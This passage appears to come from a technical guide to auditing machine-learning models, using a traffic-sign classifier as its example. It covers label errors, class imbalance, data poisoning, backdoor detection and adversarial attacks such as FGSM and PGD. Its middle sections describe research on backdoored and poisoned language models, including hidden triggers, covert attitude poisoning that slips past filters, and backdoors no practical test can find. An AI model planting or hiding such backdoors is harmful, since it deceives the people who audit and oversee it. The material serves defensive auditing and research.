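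Many of the images flagged by mistake are correctly labelled but unusual. The 2021 examples include part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, labelled "airplane". Deleting such images automatically would remove the uncommon views that a model has the fewest examples of.

Confident learning also misses many errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared it with simpler scores in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, letting each method flag as many images as there were wrong labels. One of their own scores did well in nearly every test. To compute it, they train a single model on all the data, average each image's predicted probabilities over all of training, and compare the average for the given label with the highest average for any other class. This works because a model usually learns general patterns first and memorises wrong labels later.

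| Dataset | Labels that were wrong | Missed by default confident learning | Missed by its best variant | Missed by the averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N (small photographs) | 9.0% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M (clothing) | 38.3% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N (food) | 18.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 35.1% |

The default method often flags fewer images than the test allows, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the averaged score still missed fewer errors when Pickler and colleagues limited it to flagging the same number. No method was best on every dataset, but the averaged score also needs only one round of training, so it is a good choice for a team that can save its model's predictions during training.

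Tools that look for labelling errors seem less reliable on photographs with several objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested such tools on datasets where labellers draw a box around each object, and found that for most tools, a large share of the flagged errors were false alarms. A team that trains a model to locate signs as well as classify them should allow more time to review flagged labels.

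All these methods can fail when labellers make the same mistake consistently, because the model learns the mistake. This happened in the document collection that Larson and Leach examined. Its makers had never published category definitions, and 31.3% of the items in the "letter" category had a wrong or ambiguous label. Of the items in that category that reviewers could assign to another one, 84% were memos. A model trained on these labels assigned high confidence to many of the wrong labels.

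Larson and Leach therefore wrote definitions and had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 documents, which took about two years. They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. An earlier sample of 1,000 documents from each category had underestimated the error rate in the training data by less than one percentage point, so a sample is enough for most audits. The traffic-sign team could write a definition for each class and check 100 random photographs from each, 1,000 in total. If a reviewer finds no errors among the 100 from one class, up to about 3% of that class's labels could still be wrong.

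### Measuring class imbalance

The simplest measure of class imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In the traffic-sign data this is 8,000 / 400, or 20 to 1. The ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the model does badly on the small class.

Per-class recall does show this. It is the share of photographs in a class that the model labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of these shares, with every class counting equally. Suppose a model never predicts the smallest class but gets every other test photograph right:

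| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 990 / 1,000 | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | (9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 | 90% |
| Recall on the smallest class | 0 / 10 | 0% |

Even the balanced accuracy looks respectable, so the audit should report recall for every class and highlight the lowest. Balanced accuracy can also be higher than ordinary accuracy. On a second test set that Larson and Leach built, it was higher for 13 of 15 models, by as much as 7.2 points, partly because several models did worst on handwritten pages, a large class.

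Ten test photographs are too few to measure recall well. If the model gets nine right, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If it gets 90 out of 100 right, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%. The team should collect more test photographs of the rare sign before it sets a minimum recall for that class.

### Remedies for imbalance, and when it matters for security

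The best remedy is to collect more real photographs of the small class. If the team can't get them, it can show the existing ones to the model more often or give them more weight in training. A common formula sets a class's weight to the total number of photographs divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of the class. That gives 40,000 / (10 × 400) = 10 for the smallest class and 0.5 for the largest. A wrong label in the smallest class then counts 20 times as much as one in the largest, so the team should check the small class's labels most carefully. It should also separate the training and test photographs before duplicating any, or the same photograph could end up in both sets.

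Class imbalance is a quality problem rather than a security problem if nobody can gain from the model's mistakes on the small class. For example, a car that misreads a rare picnic-area sign may annoy its passengers, but an attacker has little reason to cause the error.

Class imbalance becomes a security problem when an attacker can exploit the small class. A given number of poisoned photographs makes up a larger share of a small class, so the attacker may need fewer of them to change what the model learns about it. If the small class is "stop" or "no entry" in a traffic-sign model, someone who discovers that the model rarely recognises that sign can cause harm without poisoning anything. A sudden change in class sizes also deserves investigation, because an insider can damage a model by deleting examples.

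### How data errors damage models

Errors concentrated in one group can do much more damage than the same number spread at random. Zhu and colleagues built a program called SAVAGE to find the most damaging patterns in tables of data. The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values or wrong labels, and a limit on how many rows it may affect. SAVAGE then works as follows:

1. It picks a column that could define a group of people, such as age or occupation.
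2. It tries different ranges for that column and different error rates within the group.
3. For each attempt, it corrupts the training data, runs the whole training process, including any automatic cleaning, and measures the finished model.
4. It keeps the most damaging groups, narrows each one by adding another column, and repeats the search.

Zhu and colleagues tested a model that used census data to predict which people earned more than $50,000. They introduced missing values into 10% of the rows and repaired them with an automatic tool, BoostClean. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing gives 0.5. The worst of 100 random patterns of missing values left the AUC at 0.85, but SAVAGE found a pattern that reduced it to 0.58. Wrong labels and missing rows were more harmful than missing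 values. On the same data, either type of error in 15% of the rows reduced the AUC to below 0.6 with every cleaning tool tested.

Testing a model with error patterns that experts choose by hand can also make it look more robust than it is. An earlier benchmark tested a diabetes model with hand-made patterns of missing values and reported an F1 of 0.87 when 30% of rows were affected. SAVAGE reduced the F1 to 0.36 by removing values mainly from people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. In the hand-made patterns, whether a value was missing could not depend on whether the person had diabetes.

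SAVAGE searches for the worst case, so these results don't show how bad plausible errors usually are. They also come from fairly simple models trained on tabular data, so the figures may not apply to photographs. The traffic-sign team could still remove the night-time photographs of one class from a copy of its data, retrain, and see whether its checks detect the loss and how far that class's recall falls.

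### When cleaning makes a model worse

Automatic repairs can add errors. A common repair fills gaps in a column with the median of the remaining values. This did worse than using the average in all of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, even though the median is known for resisting extreme values. In a yes/no column, the median is the more common answer. If slightly more than half of the answers are "yes" and some of those go missing, the average would move only a little, but the median can switch to "no", and the repair then fills every gap with the wrong answer.

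Corrections for unfairness can fail in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on data in which up to 10% of the rows had wrong labels, chosen to make the model unfair. The model's gap between demographic groups was 0.22 on a scale where zero is equal treatment. A standard correction called reweighing raised the gap to 0.49 and lowered the model's F1 from 0.32 to 0.21. Another method reduced the gap to 0.01 but left the model useless, with an F1 of 0.01.

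Deleting outliers is risky for small classes. If the traffic-sign team removed the most unusual 1% of all its photographs, it would delete 400 images, as many as the smallest class contains. A rare type of sign is more likely to look unusual, so that class could lose much of its data.

Careful label corrections can substantially improve accuracy. When Larson and Leach retrained models on human-checked labels, every model's balanced accuracy on documents from other sources rose by 1.6 to 9.6 points. In the 2019 study, removing the ImageNet photographs that confident learning flagged improved accuracy moderately, though a manual check of 500 flags had found a real problem in only 58%.

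The team should keep the original data, make one type of change at a time, and compare each class's recall before and after. The comparison needs test labels that people have checked. Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models tend to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more closely than smaller ones, so a test set with the same mistakes can make the worse model look better.

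## Looking for poisoned data and backdoors

The fifth check looks for deliberately altered training data and for backdoors in the finished model. Existing methods catch many simple attacks but often fail against an attacker who has planned for them. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

### Why outlier screening misses deliberate poisoning

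The 200 stickered photographs in the traffic-sign example are ordinary apart from a small sticker and a false label, so their brightness and file size will probably be typical. If their scores are normally distributed like the rest, the z-score rule will flag about one in 370 of them. The expected number flagged is about 0.54, and there is a 58% chance that the rule flags none. It would also flag about 108 clean photographs, so a stickered one among them would not stand out.

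A person who compares photographs with their labels does much better in this example. Suppose the false label belongs to the largest class, so that 2.5% of the photographs with that label have the sticker. A reviewer who checks 100 random photographs from each class, as the label review requires, has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one with the sticker. The reviewer may still take it for a labelling mistake, so the instructions should tell reviewers to check whether the wrongly labelled photographs have anything else in common.

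An attacker can avoid this too, by using poisoned images that have correct labels and are not outliers on whatever measure the auditor uses. A reviewer would then see nothing wrong with either the image or the label.

### How few examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data an attacker controlled. This made large models look safer, because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large models are safer. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

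Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

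Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results undermine any check that tolerates a fixed percentage of suspicious data. A rule that allows 0.1% would let through 260 million suspicious tokens in the largest training set, more than 600 times as many as the attack needed. Random sampling doesn't work at this scale either. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read roughly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one. Auditors should therefore ask how many documents an outsider could have inserted. The study didn't test image classifiers, but if the result applies to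 them, doubling the traffic-sign data would halve the poisoned share without making the team any safer.

Later work has qualified the finding. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that gives a language model a favourable attitude towards a chosen person, country or religion, using training answers that never openly mention it. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A likely reason for the difference is that every clean example can dilute a general attitude, whereas clean examples rarely contain a trigger and so don't weaken the model's response to it.

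The number of poisoned examples mattered again in *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden actions in AI agents. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent took those actions even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured damage to a model's general quality instead of a backdoor. They found that the damage grew with the percentage of poisoned data, at a rate that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

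It is also unclear how far the 250-document result extends. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor produced only gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. An audit should record both the number and the percentage of suspect examples.

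### What each detection method needs

The methods differ in what the auditor must have:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (2018) | The training data and a model trained on it | A list of suspect examples |
| Activation clustering (2018) | The training data and a model trained on it | A suspect group within a class |
| Neural Cleanse (2019) | The model's weights and some clean images | A suspect class and a possible trigger |
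| Language-model scanners (2026) | The model's weights | Possible triggers or signs of tampering |

The traffic-sign team can use the first two on its own 40,000 photographs but not on the base model, because it doesn't have the publisher's training data.

### Spectral signatures

A model with a backdoor has to respond strongly to the trigger, because the trigger alone decides the answer. Poisoned images may therefore stand apart in the model's feature vectors even when their pixels look normal. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into one of the first detection methods:

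1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute every image's feature vector and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned, and train again.

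The method relies on the clean and poisoned images having clearly different average vectors. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart. At 2.5%, they must be 15.5σ apart. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the guarantee is harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison.

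Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 mislabelled images added to a class of 5,000. It removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was at most about one percentage point higher than on a clean model.

The method always produces false alarms because it removes images from every class, even classes with no poisoned images. If the traffic-sign team allowed for 200 poisoned photographs, it would remove 300 from each of ten classes. At least 2,800 of those 3,000 would be harmless, and the smallest class would lose 300 of its 400 photographs. The team should use the scores to decide which photographs to review first, and should not delete any automatically.

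Correctly labelled poison can defeat the method. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images. In most tests it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best test it found almost half.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of information in a different way. In one test, which closely resembles the traffic-sign example, they added an image of a sticky note to photographs of US stop signs and labelled the photographs as speed-limit signs.

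The method trains a model on the suspect data and records the output of its last hidden layer for each image. It then reduces each output to a few numbers and uses them to divide each class into two groups of similar images. In the tests, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different group from the clean ones.

The grouping program always makes two groups, even in a clean class, so the auditor needs a way to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest three:

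- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split about evenly, so a very small group is suspicious. This assumes that the attacker poisoned only a small share of the class.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how clearly the two groups differ. In their tests, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 worked reasonably well.
- **Retraining.** The auditor trains a new model without the group and asks it to label the removed images. If it assigns more of them to some other class than to their given one, the group is probably poisoned.

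The size rule would fail in the traffic-sign example if the false label belonged to the smallest class. The sticker would then appear in 200 of that class's 400 photographs, and an even split looks normal. Retraining could still reveal the attack. The auditor can also display each group as a mosaic of small pictures. Chen and colleagues' mosaic of a group labelled as speed limits showed stop signs with sticky notes, a mismatch that a person can recognise in seconds.

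Other researchers got worse results. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores for clean and contaminated sets of images overlapped, and that many clean sets scored among the highest, so any threshold would cause both misses and false alarms. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering also works poorly against subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel.

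The team can test either method on its own data by adding stickered photographs to a copy of the dataset, training a model on that copy and counting how many of the added photographs the method finds. The result applies only to attacks similar to the one the team planted.

### Neural Cleanse and trigger reconstruction

Neural Cleanse works without the training data. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a small patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's chosen class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure. For each class, the program searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from every other class to it. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, using

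anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

This index is the median-based outlier score from the data-quality check in another form, since dividing by 1.4826 is the same as multiplying by 0.6745. The usual threshold is 2. Suppose ten classes need patches of 30, 88, 90, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 104 and 108 pixels. The median is 96 and the MAD is 5.5, so the index for the 30-pixel class is 66 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 8, which makes that class highly suspicious.

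The 2022 evaluation wrongly interprets an index above 2 as a more than 95% chance that the model has a backdoor. The threshold is based on how often a clean class would score that high, and the program tests every class. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the lower cut-off. A clean model with ten classes would then raise a false alarm about 21% of the time, and one with 43 classes about 63% of the time.

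Clean and backdoored models can be hard to tell apart. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports anomaly indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored models and 1.32 for a clean one. All three models pass the test, and no other threshold would flag both backdoored models without also flagging the clean one.

Models trained without tampering also have shortcuts, which is one cause of false alarms. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found patches that worked for every class, including those without a backdoor. The patch for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. More complex triggers can also mislead the search. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, and it flagged "pencil sharpener" instead of the class the attacker had chosen.

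An auditor should therefore look at the reconstructed patch and test it on new images. A small patch that works reliably and is unrelated to the class is much stronger evidence than the index alone.

### Scanning language models for triggers

A trigger for a language model can be any word or phrase, so nobody can try them all. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search by using three tendencies of backdoored models:

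- They often memorise their poisoned training examples and repeat them when given the markers that open a chat.
- They pay attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their answer becomes much more predictable.
- They often respond to part of the trigger or a damaged version of it.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases, scores them on the three tendencies and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no training data or information about what the backdoor does.

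Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. It reports that the scanner was effective and had a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) provides independent support for the third tendency. It found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers.

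*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which searches for prompts close to the trigger in meaning. In one test model, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, so an investigator would have a useful clue but no proof.

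Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker who knows this could choose a behaviour with varied responses, which Microsoft says makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Microsoft also hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images, so the traffic-sign team can't rely on it.

Other methods examine the weights or the model's internal activity. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) wrote backdoors directly into the weights without poisoned data, so checking the training set would have found nothing. The researchers made 114 altered models and reported that both a language model inspecting the weights and a detector based on weight patterns could identify such changes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features to almost perfectly separate prompts containing a trigger from other prompts. But the researchers knew the triggers, so the result is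 more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

### Poison that survives every filter

Draganov and colleagues tested how much it helps a defender to know an attack's exact details. When given a description of how the Phantom Transfer attack worked and which person, country or religion it promoted, the language model GPT-5.1-mini flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Without this information, it flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. The same kind of filter caught every example of a simpler attack that used an odd trigger word.

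They also tried several of the older methods on text. This table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's chosen subject as its favourite after training on the filtered data:

| Filter | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
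| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |

None of the methods was much better than removing examples at random. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the effect in most cases but did not stop the attack. The poison seems to consist of slight wording preferences spread across thousands of examples, so no single example has to look suspicious.

Testing the finished model was more successful, at least when the attack had no trigger. The researchers asked it direct questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", and used another model to judge the answers. This method flagged the poisoned model in 100% of tests, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. It did substantially worse when the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

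### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All the methods described so far look for traces that particular attacks leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors leave no trace that a practical test could find. Their two main results differ in what the auditor can see.

The first applies to any classifier and assumes the auditor can only send it inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature to the model, like those publishers use to sign model files. Someone with the secret key can make a tiny change to any input to give it a valid signature, which makes the model return the attacker's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes the signature method is secure.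 Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The second result holds even if the auditor has the weights and all the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the starting numbers that should be random. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from one trained from random starting numbers, even if the attacker reveals the chosen numbers.

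This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, both of which rely on a layer of random features. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, are hard to solve. For a network with one hidden layer, it assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such backdoors are possible with other popular training methods. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every deep network could hide one, but it rules out a detector that works on every model.

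Poisoned data gives an attacker less power than control of training does. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If such an attacker succeeds in planting a backdoor, the model must have learned from those examples which inputs are triggers. An auditor with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn. If the backdoor makes mistakes on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the auditor's copy will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

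Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction became more successful together when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because the theorem assumes an attacker who controls the training process or the finished model. The publisher of the traffic-sign team's base model could therefore hide a backdoor in ways that a contributor of mislabelled photographs could not. The auditor still needs examples of the trigger to reconstruct the rule. Teams usually get those from red teaming or after an incident, so Kaneko's result is more useful for an investigation than for an audit before release.

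### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A team that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or remove it. The most direct way is to control the training. A team that trains its own model can choose the random numbers itself. A company that trains the model for someone else could in principle supply a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only when the company supplies computing power, not when the customer relies on it to design the training.

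Training a model from scratch on trusted data removes any backdoor in the old weights. The traffic-sign team could do this instead of fine-tuning a downloaded model, though the result would probably be less accurate. But if the 200 stickered photographs were still in the data, the new model would learn the backdoor from them.

Continuing to train the existing model takes less compute but is less reliable at removing backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened only slowly.

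Adding random noise to each input and combining the model's answers can also disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny changes. The team must know roughly how large those changes could be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Enough noise to stop a large trigger may make the model useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that repair without detection is sometimes provably possible. The approach depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is always a weighted sum of the numbers in the input x. Then, for any random input r,

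f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To get the answer for x, the user queries the model on x + r and r, with r chosen at random, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so an attacker who prepared a trigger in x can't control the model's input. Repeating this with different values of r and taking the most common result protects against occasional wrong answers. The user doesn't need access to the weights or need to know whether the model has a backdoor. Road signs have no known rule of this kind, so the traffic-sign team would have to rely on controlling its data and training.

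## Testing robustness to noise and to deliberate attack

The sixth check measures how often the finished model is still right when its input changes. In audits, "robustness" refers to the results of three different tests. A noise test alters every pixel slightly at random. A corruption test imitates problems found in real photographs, such as blur, rain and heavy compression. An attack test searches for the most damaging change within a stated limit, and a model can do fairly well on the first two tests while failing this one completely.

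RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, has separate lists for corrupted and attacked images. Six models appear on both of its lists for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. These are the accuracies of three of them:

| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 73.46% | 0.0% |
| On attacked images | 85.29% | 76.37% | 57.14% |
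| On attacked images, with extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% | 66.56% |

The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. From the first row to the second, accuracy under attack rises by 57 points, but accuracy on corrupted images rises by only 3. A good corruption score is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist attacks. The score is still useful because cars encounter rain far more often than attacks. The traffic-sign team should report each type of corruption separately, since an average can hide a model's failure to read signs in fog.

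### Why random noise says little about an attack

A linear model shows the difference most clearly. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a score above zero means "stop". A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1, each of which may change by e.

Random noise moves each value up or down by e on the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift in the score (its standard deviation) is e times the 2-norm of the weights:

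e × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change pushes the score the same way. Nothing cancels, and the shift is e times the 1-norm:

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If all the weights have the same size m, the noise shifts the score by e × m × √n and the attacker shifts it by e × m × n. The attacker's shift is √n times as large, which is about 55 times for this image.

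With weights of 0.01 and e = 8/255, typical noise moves the score by 0.017 and the attacker moves it by 0.96. An image with a score of 0.5 is practically safe from noise, which would have to move the score by 29 times the typical amount to flip the answer. The attacker can flip it, because 0.96 is nearly twice the shift needed.

The factor is smaller when a few weights dominate, and is about 44 if the weights follow a normal distribution. It grows with image size, reaching 388 for equal weights at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers.

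In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument to explain why such small changes fool models. They attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over small changes.

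Training on random noise didn't help much against deliberate attacks. In one set of tests, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of digit images that had been altered to fool it. Two networks trained with different kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while one trained on altered images misclassified 17.9%.

### The one-step attack and its repeated form

A deep network has no single list of weights for an attacker to read off, but the gradient does a similar job. It gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the model's error rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

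x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the error measure from training (the loss) and ε the size limit. The attack has four steps:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Add ε to each value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from each value with a negative one.
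4. Move any value outside the valid range back into it, and see whether the model's answer has changed.

For a linear model, a single gradient-based step finds the worst change the limit allows. In a deep network, the gradient is accurate only near the starting point, so one large step can miss the worst change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

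xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection that gives the method its name:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Take a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's signs. With a limit of 8/255, α might be 2/255.
3. Project the result, which means moving back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
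4. Repeat, often 20 to 100 times.
5. Start again from other random points. The model fails on the image if any attempt succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that more restarts would not have found much stronger attacks. They also used PGD to generate training images, a method called adversarial training. They reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%, and few defences from that period have dropped so little.

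### AutoAttack

PGD can fail if someone chooses a poor step size or loss, and a weak attack makes the model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which has become the standard test:

| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
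| Targeted APGD | The same search, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class |
| Square Attack | Tries random square patches up to 5,000 times and keeps those that help, using only the model's outputs |

The two APGD attacks start with a step twice the limit on the perturbation's size. At set checkpoints, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled.

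AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with it, and all but two had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't regard it as the strongest possible attack.

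### Choosing the norm and the size limit

A limit on the attacker's changes needs a norm, which is a way of measuring the total change, and a maximum size. For CIFAR-10, with values from 0 to 1, researchers often use these:

| Norm | What it measures | Typical limit | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | Largest change to any one value | 8/255 | Change every pixel very slightly |
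| 2-norm | Square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | Make moderate changes in some areas |
| 1-norm | Sum of all the changes | 12 | Change a few pixels drastically |

Robustness under one norm doesn't carry over to another. A model that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019 has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench's infinity-norm list. *Mind the box* (2021) measured its robust accuracy as 8.3% under a 1-norm limit of 12.

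The threat model should determine the limit on changes to the input before anyone runs an attack. If users upload image files, someone can alter every pixel, and the infinity-norm is a reasonable choice. The limit should be the largest change the attacker could make without being caught. A limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector recognised nearly all of AutoAttack's images at that limit. But a real attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it, which AutoAttack doesn't do. The finding is therefore a better reason to include the detector in the test than to lower the limit. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), argues more broadly that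 common robustness measures are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks.

Someone attacking the traffic-sign model from outside the car, for example, can't edit the camera's pixels but can put a sticker on a sign. A more realistic test allows any colours inside a patch covering, say, 5% of the sign and no changes elsewhere. The same patch must work at different distances, angles and lighting conditions, so the attack averages the gradient over many random versions of the scene. The team should then print the best patches and photograph them on real signs, because printers and cameras alter colours. This test searches for new patterns that fool the model and can easily miss a trigger planted during training.

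The team must also decide what to assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The base model in the example is public, so an attacker could develop a patch on it and try the same patch on the car. The audit should therefore use white-box attacks.

### What a score of 45% means

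Suppose AutoAttack leaves the traffic-sign model with 450 correct answers on its 1,000 test photographs, a robust accuracy of 45%. A different sample of photographs would give a slightly different score. The standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) = 0.0157,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3 points. The result is therefore consistent with anything from 42% to 48%. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,500.

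As with recall, the margin is far wider for a single small class. If the model correctly classifies five of the ten photographs in the smallest class under attack, the interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

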